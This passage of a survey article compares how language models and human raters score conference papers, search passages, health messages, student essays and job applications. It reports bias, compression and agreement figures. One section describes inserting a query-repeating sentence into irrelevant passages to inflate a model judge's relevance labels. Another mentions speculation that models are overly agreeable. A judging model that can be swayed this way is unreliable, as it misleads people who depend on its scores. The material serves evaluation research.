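*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* also compares three prompts on the same ICLR papers. The standard prompt included, for each possible score, one reference paper that had received that score from all its human reviewers. Another omitted the reference papers, and the third told the model to be the harshest member of a top programme committee and to assume that most submissions were mediocre or flawed.

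| Prompt | Papers scored 3 | Papers scored 5 | Papers scored 6 | Papers scored 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With reference papers | 3% | 15% | 32% | 50% |
| Without reference papers | 1% | 2% | 31% | 66% |
| Harsh reviewer | 7% | 13% | 73% | 7% |

These percentages give average scores of about 6.8, 7.3 and 5.8. The wording of the prompt could therefore move the average by 1.5 points, more than the 1.16-point gap between the model and the human reviewers. The harsh prompt mostly replaced 8s with 6s, which lowered the scores without spreading them out.

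Studies of ICLR 2026 disagree in a similar way. All three models tested by Fichtl and colleagues gave papers much higher scores than the human reviewers did. But *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), which covers 300 papers from the same conference, reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored rejected papers and accepted posters fairly close to the human reviewers, and scored papers accepted for oral presentation lower than the humans did. All three models in that study used a narrower range of scores than the human reviewers.

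*Style over Substance?* (2026) set aside one human reviewer for each of 504 ICLR 2026 papers, then measured how far that reviewer and each model were from the average of the other reviewers' scores. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closer to that average than the human reviewer did. The MAE was about 12% of the length of the scale for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 17% for the human reviewer, 19% for GPT-5.5 and 21% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. MAE ignores the direction of errors, so these figures don't show which raters were lenient. The comparison also favours raters who stay near the middle of the scale, because one person's scores usually vary more than a panel's average does.

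Accept-or-reject decisions vary just as much between models. In *GUIDE*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) ran the reviewing program from AI Scientist, a system that automates research, on 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2025. The conference had accepted about 32% of them. The program accepted 85.4% when it ran on DeepSeek-R1, 69.2% on QwQ-32B and 17.1% on GPT-4.1-nano. The researchers had replaced GPT-4o-mini because it tended to reject everything.

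### Search relevance

Yu and colleagues tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on passages from the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks at TREC. Human assessors had graded each passage from 0 to 3. All four models rated the passages too high on average in both years.

| Model | Too high, 2019 | Too low, 2019 | MBE, 2019 | Too high, 2020 | Too low, 2020 | MBE, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
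| Gemma 3 4B | 61.8% | 8.4% | +0.74 | 66.5% | 5.4% | +0.90 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 49.7% | 12.2% | +0.56 | 51.1% | 8.0% | +0.69 |
| Mistral 7B | 54.2% | 10.5% | +0.56 | 55.1% | 7.5% | +0.65 |
| Qwen3 8B | 47.0% | 10.3% | +0.46 | 44.6% | 6.6% | +0.52 |

The models' labels were too high 4 to 12 times as often as they were too low. Most errors were moderate. The models often gave an irrelevant passage a 1 or a 2 but rarely a 3.

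The labels are clearly too high, but it is harder to tell how much of this is leniency and how much is inaccuracy. Agreement with the assessors was poor, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.09 and 0.24, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. In the judging pools described earlier, where 64% of passages had grade 0, the average grade must lie between about 0.5 and 0.8. Someone who picked labels at random would average 1.5, which is 0.7 to 1.0 too high. The biases in the table are mostly no larger than that, so a model that can't tell the grades apart would produce much the same result.

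The models also made yes-or-no judgements, with an MBE between +0.08 and +0.43. Yu and colleagues conclude that models may be better suited to such coarse decisions. But the yes-or-no scale spans only one point, while the graded scale spans three. As a share of the scale's length, the bias was larger for yes-or-no judgements in three of the eight comparisons, including both for Gemma.

The models gave high probabilities even to their wrong labels, almost as high as to their correct ones. Gemma's average probability for 2019 was 0.987 when it correctly labeled a passage relevant and 0.989 when it did so wrongly. For the other models the difference was at most about 0.04. Discarding low-probability labels would therefore remove correct labels as well as wrong ones.

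In another test, the models had to choose the better of two passages that humans had graded differently. Each pair appeared in both orders, and the researchers counted a tie when a model's choice changed with the order. Ties made up 24% to 45% of the comparisons. When a model chose consistently, it was right 85% to 93% of the time. The researchers interpret the ties as overrating of the worse passage, but they could also result from underrating the better passage or from a preference for whichever passage comes first or second.

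Yu and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite passages to see what the models were responding to. It rewrote them in the active voice, in the passive voice, as summaries and as longer versions, and only rewrites that Gemini judged to have the same meaning were kept. Active and passive versions had almost the same effect. Summaries consistently got lower labels. Longer versions raised the labels of passages that a model had first graded low, but could lower the labels of passages it had graded high.

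The result for summaries is more convincing than the result for longer versions. The researchers chose the passages by the model's own first label, and labels at the ends of the scale can only move inward, so almost any disturbance would push them toward the middle. This could explain the mixed effect of longer versions, but not a consistent drop for summaries. But a summary may leave out a detail that the searcher needs, and the researchers checked for this only with another language model.

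The last experiment added one sentence to the start of passages that both the assessors and the model had labelled irrelevant. For the query "do goldfish grow", one version of the sentence answered the question without using the words "goldfish" or "grow". Another mentioned both words only as an example of word grouping, and a third repeated the query.

The sentence with the answer usually raised the label to 1 or 2, rarely to 3. The sentence that only mentioned the query words had about the same effect on Gemma, but Qwen mostly stayed at 0. Repeating the query led Gemma to give most of these irrelevant passages a 3, while Mistral and Qwen were much less affected. Matching words alone can therefore cause overrating, at least in some models. Search engines often retrieve passages because they share words with the query, which may be why real search results are a hard test.

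All four models are small by current standards, and the study used variations of a single prompt. Some may also have seen the TREC labels in training, which would make them look more accurate than they are. *NormasTCU* (2026), which presents a Brazilian Portuguese test collection, tests a larger model, DeepSeek 3.2. All the human annotators agreed on 437 pairs of queries and documents, so disagreement among them can't explain DeepSeek's mismatches there. It matched their label on about 75% of these pairs, mostly by recognising irrelevant documents.

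### Health

In health, the clearest case of overestimation comes from a test for people who counsel suicidal patients. The revised Suicide Intervention Response Inventory (SIRI-2) contains 24 remarks by a patient, each with two possible replies from a clinician. Test-takers rate all 48 replies from −3 (highly inappropriate) to +3 (highly appropriate). The reference scores come from a panel of expert suicidologists recruited in the 1990s.

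McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025), in *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation*, gave this test to three models in the summer of 2024, with the original instructions and no examples. On average, ChatGPT-4o rated the replies 0.87 points higher than the experts did, Gemini 1.5 Pro 0.73 points higher and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61 points higher. The 95% confidence intervals all excluded zero, and each model rated at least 36 of the 48 replies higher than the experts did.

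Score compression can't explain these overestimates, because the experts' average was −0.20 and a model that gave every reply a 0 would have been only 0.20 points too high on average. ChatGPT and Claude also spread their scores slightly more widely than the experts did, and their correlations with the experts were 0.93 and 0.96. They ranked the replies in nearly the same order as the experts but scored them too high. Gemini's correlation was 0.81 and its scores were less spread out, so its errors were more mixed.

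The total SIRI-2 score is the sum of the absolute differences from the experts' ratings, so lower is better. Claude scored 36.7, ChatGPT 45.7 and Gemini 54.5. In earlier studies, master's-level counsellors scored 54.7 before suicide-intervention training and 41.0 after it. Dividing ChatGPT's total by 48 gives an MAE of about 0.95, barely more than its MBE of 0.87, so nearly all of its error was overestimation. The total shows that ChatGPT did about as well as a trained counsellor, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT overrated what clinicians say to suicidal patients.

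Newer models showed a bias of similar size on public health messages. In February 2026, Di Pumpo, Villani and colleagues had ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro grade 101 messages that three experts had already graded (*LLM-as-a-judge for infection prevention and control and antimicrobial resistance impact*, 2026). The experts and the models gave each message five grades from 1 to 5, for reliability, information quality, persuasiveness, contribution to fighting antimicrobial resistance, and overall quality. The median total was 16 out of 25 for the experts, 18 for Claude and Gemini, and 19 for ChatGPT.

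The average grade, calculated from the published counts of each grade, was 3.03 for the experts, 3.62 for ChatGPT, 3.63 for Claude and 3.74 for Gemini. The models' MBE was therefore about 0.6 to 0.7 points too high. The experts' average is almost exactly the midpoint of the scale, so a simple pull toward the middle again can't explain the higher grades. The experts gave the lowest grade 11.7% of the time, while Claude and Gemini never gave it. But changing all the experts' 1s to 2s would raise their average by only 0.12, so the shortage of 1s from the models explains little of the gap.

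The bias varied with the quality being rated. All three models gave far higher scores than the experts for how much a message would help against antimicrobial resistance. For information quality, Claude and Gemini scored the messages lower than the experts did, and ChatGPT's scores did not clearly differ from the experts'. Di Pumpo and colleagues suggest that Claude and Gemini may have marked messages down for missing citations, but did not test this. Language models wrote all of the messages, so the results may not apply to messages written by people.

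Model scores are closer to human scores on longer checklists, but the total can hide larger errors. In *Using Generative AI to Appraise the Quality of Medical Education Research Studies* (Aldalou, Brooks and colleagues, 2026), three models scored 1,423 studies with a standard instrument that covers six aspects of study methods and has a maximum of 18 points. The human average was 11.79. GPT-5 averaged 0.14 points lower, Claude Sonnet 4 0.53 higher and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.93 higher.

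All three models gave the studies lower scores than the humans did for sampling and higher scores for evidence of validity. These errors partly cancel in the total, so GPT-5's small MBE doesn't mean it applied the instrument as the humans had. Aldalou and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the separate scores as well as the total.

Gemini's scores exceeded the human scores most for the weakest studies, and the gap shrank as quality rose. The evidence is a sloping Bland–Altman plot, which doesn't prove compression when one set of scores varies less than the other, as Gemini's did here (a standard deviation of 1.75, against 2.00 for the human scores).

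### What a gap from human raters can establish

These comparisons show that particular models, given particular prompts, gave higher or lower scores than particular groups of people. Ordinary disagreement between raters is not enough to explain the larger gaps. Reviewers typically differ by about 1.0 to 1.5 points on a ten-point scale, according to earlier work that Akella and colleagues cite. Most of these differences cancel out over hundreds of papers, although a tendency shared by all the human raters would not.

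Conference reviewers know that the conference will reject most papers, and they may give low scores to help it do so. That reason to be strict doesn't apply to a model that compares a paper with the wording of the scale. GPT-5-mini's average score fell sharply under the harsh prompt, which included an instruction to assume that most submissions were flawed, so some of the gap in other studies may reflect what their prompts left out. Missing instructions can't explain the whole gap, because GPT-5-mini's scores were still 1.16 points too high when it had a reference paper for every score.

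The choice of experts matters in the health studies too. More than 1,000 of the 1,423 human scores for medical education studies came from a single dataset, so the models were largely compared with one team's way of using the instrument. On the SIRI-2, Italian psychiatrists totaled 55.7 and Italian general practitioners 91.1, both further from the expert panel than any of the three models. Those totals don't show whether the doctors were also too generous. If they were, a study that used them as the reference might have found little or no overestimation.

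Differences between models are easier to interpret because they don't depend on the human scores. Llama 3.3 70B scored ICLR 2025 papers 2.35 points higher on average than GPT-5.4 did, with the same papers and instructions. At least one of the two averages must therefore be more than a point away from the right one, whatever that is.

A model that keeps its scores near the middle of the scale will overrate weak items, which can look like leniency. This could account for much of the bias in search, but it accounts for less in peer review. The human average for the 50 ICLR 2026 papers in the study by Fichtl and colleagues was 4.3, so a model that gave every paper a score near the middle of the scale would be roughly a point too high. GPT-5 was 2.5 points too high, and Llama 4 and Qwen3 were both 3.6 points too high.

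The age and size of the models also limit how far the results apply to current ones. The search study used small models, and the suicide study used models from 2024. But the public health study found a clear upward bias in models from late 2025 and early 2026. In peer review, some models are lenient and others released in the same month are severe, so a newer model could be either.

None of these comparisons can show why a model scores too high. Di Pumpo and colleagues suspect that post-training on human preferences rewards agreeable answers, and Akella and colleagues also suggest that the models are overly agreeable. Neither study compared models with and without such training. Fluent writing, missing context and inaccuracy could all produce a similar gap. The experiments with inserted sentences and altered prompts identify causes, because the researchers changed one thing and kept the items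 the same, but those causes explain only part of the bias.

The comparisons also can't show whether the models or the human raters are right. Di Pumpo and colleagues say they treat the expert grades as a benchmark, not as the truth. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In peer review, later citations offer a partial check, and human reviewers have no clear advantage on it. Their scores correlated at 0.14 with the number of citations after five years, compared with 0.21 for gpt-oss-120b's scores. Both correlations are weak, and citations depend on a topic's popularity as well as the quality of the work. Because a correlation doesn't depend on the overall level of the scores, neither figure shows whose scores were too high.

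## Essay grading: models compared with human raters

Researchers have studied essay grading in more detail than most other scoring tasks because large public collections of student essays come with human scores. Essay grading is the main exception to the upward bias in peer review, search and health, since most models in recent large tests score essays lower on average than human raters do. But many of the same models overrate the weakest essays and underrate the strongest.

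### Earlier reports of harsh and lenient models

Two studies from 2024 reached opposite conclusions. In *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?*, Kundu and Barbosa (2024) tested ChatGPT and Llama on essays from the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP), a 2012 competition. Two human raters had scored one set of 1,783 essays from 1 to 6, averaging 4.26 and 4.27. Llama averaged 3.62 and never gave more than a 4, while ChatGPT averaged 1.90. On another set, where the total is the sum of four separate scores, the human raters averaged about 8 and the models averaged 2.07 and 2.66.

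In *Can AI grade your essays?* (Seßler, Fürstenberg and colleagues, 2024), 37 teachers graded 20 stories by German pupils in Years 7 and 8, also from 1 to 6. The teachers' average was 3.65, compared with 4.34 for GPT-4, 4.41 for OpenAI's o1 and 4.60 for Mixtral. Llama 3 averaged 3.55, close to the teachers, but this does not show that it graded accurately, because its scores had almost no correlation with theirs and were very inconsistent when it scored the same story again.

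The two studies used different languages, kinds of writing, prompts and models, so they can't show which of these differences mattered. In a later test, Jiao and colleagues had ten models score 120 pieces of Chinese writing by US college students, using prompts that included scored examples. The two human raters averaged 3.49 and 3.93 out of 6. No model averaged higher than the more lenient rater. o1 averaged 3.01, although its preview version had scored the German stories 0.76 points too high.

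*Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) reviews 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025 and concludes that agreement depends heavily on context. Most of the models in these early studies are now out of date.

### Eighteen open models on the same essays

In November 2026, Rangel and Davalos removed most of these differences by giving 18 open models the same prompt and the same 1,000 essays. The essays came from ASAP 2.0, a newer collection of argumentative writing by US students in grades 6 to 10.

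The models' mean bias error (MBE) ranged from −0.49 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to +0.28 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on a scale from 1 to 6. On average, 12 of the 18 models scored below the human raters and six above. Half were within 0.15 points of zero. Sampling error on 1,000 essays is roughly 0.06 points either way, so three of the 12 negative averages are too close to zero to show that those models score lower than humans. Two versions of the same model could also differ, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash at −0.04 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro at +0.28. Rangel and Davalos conclude that the earlier reports of harsh and lenient scoring apply to particular models, not language models in general.

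The models' agreement with the human raters varied more than their average error did. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) ranged from 0.268 to 0.604, compared with 0.745 between human raters. Model size predicted agreement poorly. Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, reached 0.578, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion, reached 0.472. Newer releases weren't reliably better either. GLM-5.3 reached 0.50, while its predecessor, GLM-5.2, had the highest QWK, 0.604.

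Four Claude models scored only the first 50 essays. Claude Fable 5.1 reached a QWK of 0.748 and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.734, about the same as human raters. Because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval for Fable 5.1 is wide (0.59 to 0.85) and overlaps with those of the best open models. The study gives no average signed error for the Claude models, so it is unclear whether they were lenient or severe.

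All 18 open models compressed the scale. Overall, 97% of their scores were 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% for human raters. The median model gave a matching extreme score to only 3% of the 72 essays that humans had scored 5 or 6, and to 8% of the 79 essays they had scored 1. Kimi-K2.6 compressed the scale like the others, even though its MBE was close to zero (−0.01).

A straight line through the two averages given earlier, 2.15 for essays that humans scored 1 and 4.00 for those they scored 6, shows how compression can produce an average error near zero:

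model score ≈ 1.78 + 0.37 × human score

Along the line, model scores go from too high to too low at a human score of 1.78 / (1 − 0.37), or about 2.8. At the sample's average human score of 2.94, the line gives an MBE of about −0.07, close to the actual average of −0.08 over the 18 models. The line is an illustration rather than a fit, because it uses only the two ends of the scale, and only ten essays had a human score of 6.

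Comparing essay topics is a rough way to test whether compression determines the sign of the error. If it does, models should score essays furthest below human raters on topics where human scores are high.

| Essay topic | Average human score | Median MBE of the 18 models | MBE from the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seagoing Cowboys | 2.52 | +0.11 | +0.19 |
| Exploring Venus | 2.72 | −0.01 | +0.07 |
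| Car-free cities | 2.92 | +0.12 | −0.06 |
| Face on Mars | 3.04 | 0.00 | −0.14 |
| Facial action coding | 3.04 | −0.07 | −0.14 |
| Electoral College | 3.06 | −0.24 | −0.15 |
| Driverless cars | 3.23 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The two topics with the highest human averages had the most negative errors, and the topic with the lowest human average had one of the two positive errors. This pattern is loose, and the essays on car-free cities don't fit it.

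The same line gives an error of about −0.9 for essays with a human average of 4.27, as in the first set that Kundu and Barbosa used. Compression of this kind could account for all of Llama's error on that set, which was about −0.65, but not all of ChatGPT's, which was −2.4. These figures are only suggestive, because the older essays had a different marking guide.

Errors in the human scores also flatten such a line. If two human raters agree at about 0.745, a model that scored every essay at its true quality would produce a slope of about 0.75. The slope here is 0.37, so errors in the human scores explain well under half of the flattening.

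### Essay length

The models' errors also depended on essay length. The rank correlation between length and score was 0.42 for the median model and 0.73 for the human raters. The median model scored the shortest fifth of the essays (up to 234 words) 0.52 points too high and the longest fifth (478 words or more) 0.78 points too low. *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that GPT and Llama models gave short or underdeveloped essays higher scores than humans did.

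Compression alone would produce much of this pattern. The human raters gave the shortest fifth of essays an average score of 1.88 and the longest fifth 4.07. The line above does not use essay length, but at those averages it gives errors of +0.60 and −0.78, almost the same as the observed errors.

But length does seem to matter separately. Among essays with similar model scores, human scores still correlated with length (0.64). Models and humans also agreed best on the topics where human scores depended least on length. At least two thirds of the models missed the human score by two points or more on 36 essays, which were unusual in length. The 24 that the models scored too low had a median length of 674 words, and the 12 that they scored too high had a median of 236.

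These results don't show whether the models or the human raters are at fault. Longer essays may contain better arguments that the models undervalue, or the human raters may reward length for its own sake. Length alone, converted to the 1–6 scale using 100 human-scored essays, predicted the human scores better than any of the 18 models did. Rangel and Davalos suggest that models which give less weight to length may be closer to the marking guide's criteria.

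The weak link with length may also be specific to this collection. Kucia and colleagues found a similar gap on ASAP 2.0, where correlations with length were 0.71 for human raters and 0.47 for Llama 3.1 70B. On ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by learners of English, the model's correlation was higher, at 0.33 compared with 0.18 for the human raters.

### A pre-registered audit of severity

Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and the analysis of an August 2026 audit before collecting any data, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. The audit covers 2,377 essays, of which 977 are practice essays for Brazil's school-leaving exam and 1,400 are English essays from four of the original ASAP sets. Twelve models scored each Brazilian essay three times, and 11 of them did the same for the English essays. The provider had withdrawn access to the twelfth, Claude Sonnet 4, before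 the English part began.

| Model | MBE, Brazilian essays (out of 1,000) | Correlation with human scores, Brazilian essays | MBE, English essays (% of the scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | −19.1 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | −11.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 | −21.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | −55 | 0.49 | −16.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | −21.7 |
| Nova Pro | −63 | 0.51 | −16.7 |
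| Claude Sonnet 4 | −101 | 0.51 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −127 | 0.55 | −17.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | 0.52 | −31.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | −17.8 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | −21.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | −18.4 |

On the Brazilian essays, 11 of the 12 models scored below the human reference. Their correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, so correlation gives little basis for choosing between them. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest correlation but scored the essays 147 points too low on average.

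The English essays give firmer evidence of severity because two trained raters had scored each one. All 11 models scored lower than these raters on all four sets. On the first set, which Kundu and Barbosa also used, the models scored half a point to 2.1 points too low on a scale from 1 to 6. The two raters differed on average by at most 1% of the scale in any set, while the most lenient and most severe models differed by 15% to 33%.

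That comparison exaggerates the difference, since the highest and lowest of 11 models will usually be further apart than two raters. Sunkavalli therefore also compared standard deviations, and the models' average scores still varied 8 to 15 times as much as those of trained raters.

Updating a model could considerably change how severely it graded. In the audit, each of the five version changes shifted the average score on the Brazilian essays by more than chance would explain.

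| Change of version | Change in average score (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

The two Sonnet updates shifted scores in opposite directions, so the direction of one update doesn't predict the next. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between terms, its students' average score would seem to fall by 133 points, even if their writing had not changed. That is about three quarters of a standard deviation of the human scores.

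Agreement with human raters, measured by QWK, clearly changed in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had predicted that updates would shift severity without affecting agreement. From Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, QWK fell from 0.36 to 0.25, while the correlation rose slightly, from 0.51 to 0.53.

All the models ran on one commercial platform, so some of the shifts could come from changes to the platform's software. The audit also limited each answer to 100 tokens, which left no room for the model to reason before giving a score. Models that reason at length might be more or less severe.

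### Testing whether the compression is real

On the Brazilian essays, the models scored the weakest fifth 62 points too high on average and the strongest fifth 216 points too low. Regression to the mean would produce part of this difference.

The ASAP essays allow a fairer test. Sunkavalli grouped them by the first human rater's scores and measured each model's error against the second rater's, the approach described earlier for noisy reference scores. As a control, Sunkavalli compared the two raters in the same way.

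The result depended on the essay set. In sets 1 and 7, all 11 models became more severe as essay quality rose, which is consistent with compression. The median change was −0.72 points in set 1, where the scale spans 5 points, and −3.28 in set 7, where it spans 12. The human comparison showed the opposite trend in both sets, so regression to the mean can't explain these results.

Set 2 showed no compression. In set 8, which contains long narrative essays, the pattern reversed. The models were harsher on weak stories than on strong ones, and the median change was +2.04 on a scale that spans 25 points. Sunkavalli therefore treats the Brazilian figures as upper limits on the true compression.

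Jiao and colleagues also found no clear central tendency in their ten models and a slight one in the two human raters. They looked for raters whose scores varied less than a statistical model of the whole group predicted. A tendency that most of the group shared would be hard to detect this way, and the study had only 30 students.

### University assignments

Compression was stronger in university work. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) used 761 psychology assignments from three UK universities, each with an official mark out of 100. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked them without scored examples. The researchers first tried 27 prompts per model on a fifth of the assignments, then applied the most accurate one to the other 608.

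Even with the selected prompts, all three models marked too low on average at all three universities.

| Model | Cambridge | Manchester Metropolitan | Nottingham |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −4.2 | −3.4 | −3.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.6 | −2.8 | −2.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −1.1 | −1.8 | −0.8 |

The errors at the ends of the scale were much larger than these averages. The models gave work that humans had marked below 50 an average of 11.6 marks too many, enough to turn a failing 35 into a comfortable pass. They gave first-class work, which starts at 70, an average of 11.9 marks too few. When humans had marked one assignment 10 points higher than another, the models marked it only 2.5 to 3 points higher.

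Noisy human marks can't explain all of this. In published studies of similar marking, the correlation between two markers ranges from 0.47 to 0.93. Even at 0.47, a model that marked perfectly would give about 4.7 more marks for each 10-point increase in the human mark.

Compression alone would produce a negative average error for these students, although Corsi and colleagues describe the low averages as a second bias on top of it. The errors changed from too high to too low at a mark of about 60, and average marks at the three universities ranged from about 62 to 68. A weaker group, with an average of 55, would probably have received marks that were too high on average.

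Combining the models didn't solve the problem, because their errors were similar. All three erred in the same direction on 63% of the assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. Some of these shared errors may be the human marker's, since one overly generous mark would make all three models look too harsh.

Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reports on research in which two versions of ChatGPT gave 50 undergraduate bioscience essays higher marks, on average, than human markers did.

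### Grammar and content

An overall score can also hide opposite errors on different qualities of an essay. Kucia and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B score each of several qualities from 1 to 5. One prompt only named the qualities, and the other included the full marking guide.

| Quality | Essay collection | MBE, names only | MBE, full marking guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | DREsS | +0.18 | +0.02 |
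| Organisation | DREsS | −0.24 | −0.40 |
| Language | DREsS | −0.50 | −0.62 |
| Cohesion | ELLIPSE | −0.12 | −0.55 |
| Syntax | ELLIPSE | −0.48 | −0.73 |
| Vocabulary | ELLIPSE | −0.55 | −0.67 |
| Phraseology | ELLIPSE | −0.74 | −1.07 |
| Grammar | ELLIPSE | −1.04 | −0.95 |
| Conventions | ELLIPSE | −1.05 | −1.03 |

The model was most severe on grammar and on conventions such as punctuation, and closest to the human raters on content. With the shorter prompt, its mean absolute error (MAE) for grammar was 1.06, barely larger than the size of its mean bias error (MBE), so almost all of its grammar errors were underestimates.

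Both collections consist of essays by English learners. Kucia and colleagues suggest that human raters overlook mistakes as long as the meaning is clear. The prompts also didn't specify the writers' age or first language, so the model may have compared them with native speakers. The study didn't test either explanation.

Relative to human raters, models also scored language lower than content in Chinese and German. In the Chinese study, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 scored task completion only 0.1 to 0.2 points below the average of the two human raters, but language use about 0.8 points below it. In the German study, although Seßler and colleagues told the models that the writer was 13 years old, o1 gave spelling and punctuation 2.91, against the teachers' 3.43. It rated the logic of the plot 1.26 points higher than the teachers did. With only 20 stories, the gap for spelling was not statistically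 significant.

The same model may therefore look severe under a marking guide that heavily weights correct language and accurate or lenient under one that gives more weight to ideas. This could help explain the contrast with peer review, where reviewers mainly judge ideas and most authors write fluently, but no study here has tested this explanation.

### How far a model's bias carries over to other essays

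Models usually score essays lower than human raters do. This was true of most models in the two large comparisons. All five models that Kucia and colleagues tested also scored below the human raters on average in all three of their essay collections, with both prompts. But there are too many exceptions to treat severity as a general rule, including six of the 18 open models, Llama 3.3 on the Brazilian essays and several models in the German study.

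A model's severity also varies with what it is grading. Llama 3.3 70B was the most lenient model on the Brazilian essays, but on the English ones it was more severe than six of the other ten. It rated conference papers 1.5 to 2.4 points too high in one of the peer-review studies described earlier. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b also gave conference papers high scores, but it scored essays too low on average in ASAP 2.0, ELLIPSE and DREsS.

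Studies can get different results even with the same model and essay collection. Two studies, one by Rangel and Davalos and the other by Kucia and colleagues, tested gpt-oss-20b on ASAP 2.0 with the official marking guide. The model's QWK was almost identical, at 0.268 and 0.261, but its MBE was −0.49 in one study and −1.11 in the other. The studies used different prompts and ran the model differently, and either could explain the difference in MBE.

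Sunkavalli tested the effect of wording by rewriting the marking instructions without changing their meaning. The order of the models from harshest to most lenient stayed nearly the same in Portuguese (rank correlation 0.89) but changed considerably in English (0.56). Asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones also changed severity on the same Brazilian essays. The shift ranged across models from 0.79 standard deviations in one direction to 0.41 in the other.

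Compression is more consistent than either direction or severity. It appeared in all 18 open models and at all three UK universities, and it remained after the check for regression to the mean on two of the four ASAP sets. Models are therefore most likely to overestimate weak essays, even if they are severe on average. The long narratives in set 8 suggest that this may not hold for every kind of essay.

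## Tests where the right answer is known

When a model scores essays or papers higher than human raters do, the model may be overestimating or the humans may be strict. Strict raters can't explain the gap when the right answer comes from a record of what happened or from how researchers built the test. In such tests, GPT-5-mini rated executives and job applicants up to 0.7 points too high on a five-point scale, and other models overstated the chance that their own answers were right by 22 to 59 percentage points. But GPT-5-mini's ratings of workers with measured performance had almost no bias, and some predictions of experimental results were far too low.

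### Chief executives and job applications

Rilke and Sliwka ran three tests of GPT-5-mini, each with a more certain correct answer than the one before. The first is the sorting of S&P 500 chief executives into fifths described earlier, where the correct average is 3. The model put 0.2% of them in the bottom fifth, 3.4% in the second, 49.3% in the middle, 33.6% in the fourth and 13.5% in the top.

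Asking for fifths raised the average rating slightly, from 3.41 with ordinary appraisal labels ("unsatisfactory" to "outstanding") to 3.57. Any number of people can get each label, so 3.41 isn't necessarily wrong. But telling the model the correct distribution didn't remove the leniency. The researchers suspect that the model learned it from public writing about business leaders, which tends to be positive.

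They then put the executives into random groups of three or five and had the model rate the members of each group in a single prompt. Human supervisors tend to spread their ratings more, and rate more accurately, when they compare employees side by side. The model's ratings also spread out, but mostly upward. Even in groups of five, it put only 0.8% of the executives in the bottom fifth.

The researchers also had GPT-5-mini write applications for three entry-level jobs, telling it which fifth of all applications each text should belong to in quality. Another instance of the model then rated the texts without seeing this instruction. Each fifth had the same number of applications, so the average rating should again have been 3.

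| Average rating | One at a time | Groups of three | Groups of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives, labels | 3.41 | 3.61 | 3.62 |
| Executives, fifths | 3.57 | 3.71 | 3.68 |
| Applications, labels | 3.71 | 3.59 | 3.45 |
| Applications, fifths | 3.68 | 3.58 | 3.19 |

Group rating raised the executives' scores but lowered those of the applications. Rilke and Sliwka suggest that comparison corrects whichever error is stronger. The model had put about half of the executives in the middle grade, and comparison let it move more of them up. It had rated many applications too high, and comparison showed which ones were weaker.

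When GPT-5-mini rated applications one at a time by fifths, it gave 95% of the average ones a 4 instead of a 3. Those planned for the second-lowest fifth got an average of about 3.5 instead of 2. The mean absolute error (MAE) and the mean bias error (MBE) were both 0.68, so almost every error was an overestimate. Score compression can't explain these ratings, because a model that only pulled scores toward the middle would rate the average applications correctly.

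The applications may not match their planned quality, though. The published example from the bottom fifth is one long, rambling sentence that admits to little experience, but it is polite and mostly grammatical, and real employers may see worse. If GPT-5-mini wrote weak applications that were better than the instruction called for, some of the high ratings were correct. This would also help explain why the average came closest to 3 in groups of five, where the model could compare the texts.

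### Workers with measured performance

The third test used 260 online workers who had typed out the text in hard-to-read images. Each worker saw ten pages of ten images, and their true performance was the percentage of all 100 images they typed correctly. The prompt gave the model the worker's result on only one randomly chosen page, along with the average among 780 workers (42.5%) and the standard deviation (15.5 points).

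The model was no longer lenient here. When it sorted workers into fifths, one at a time, it put 16% to 22% of them in each fifth, and the average rating was 3.05. With the appraisal labels, the average was 3.02, although the model gave 57% of workers the middle grade.

Rilke and Sliwka also asked for an estimate of the worker's overall percentage and compared it with a Bayesian benchmark, the best estimate that anyone could make from the same information. One page is weak evidence. A worker who gets 7 images out of 10 right may be very good, or may have had a lucky or easy page, so the best estimate lies between 70% and the average of 42.5%:

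estimate = average + w × (page score − average)

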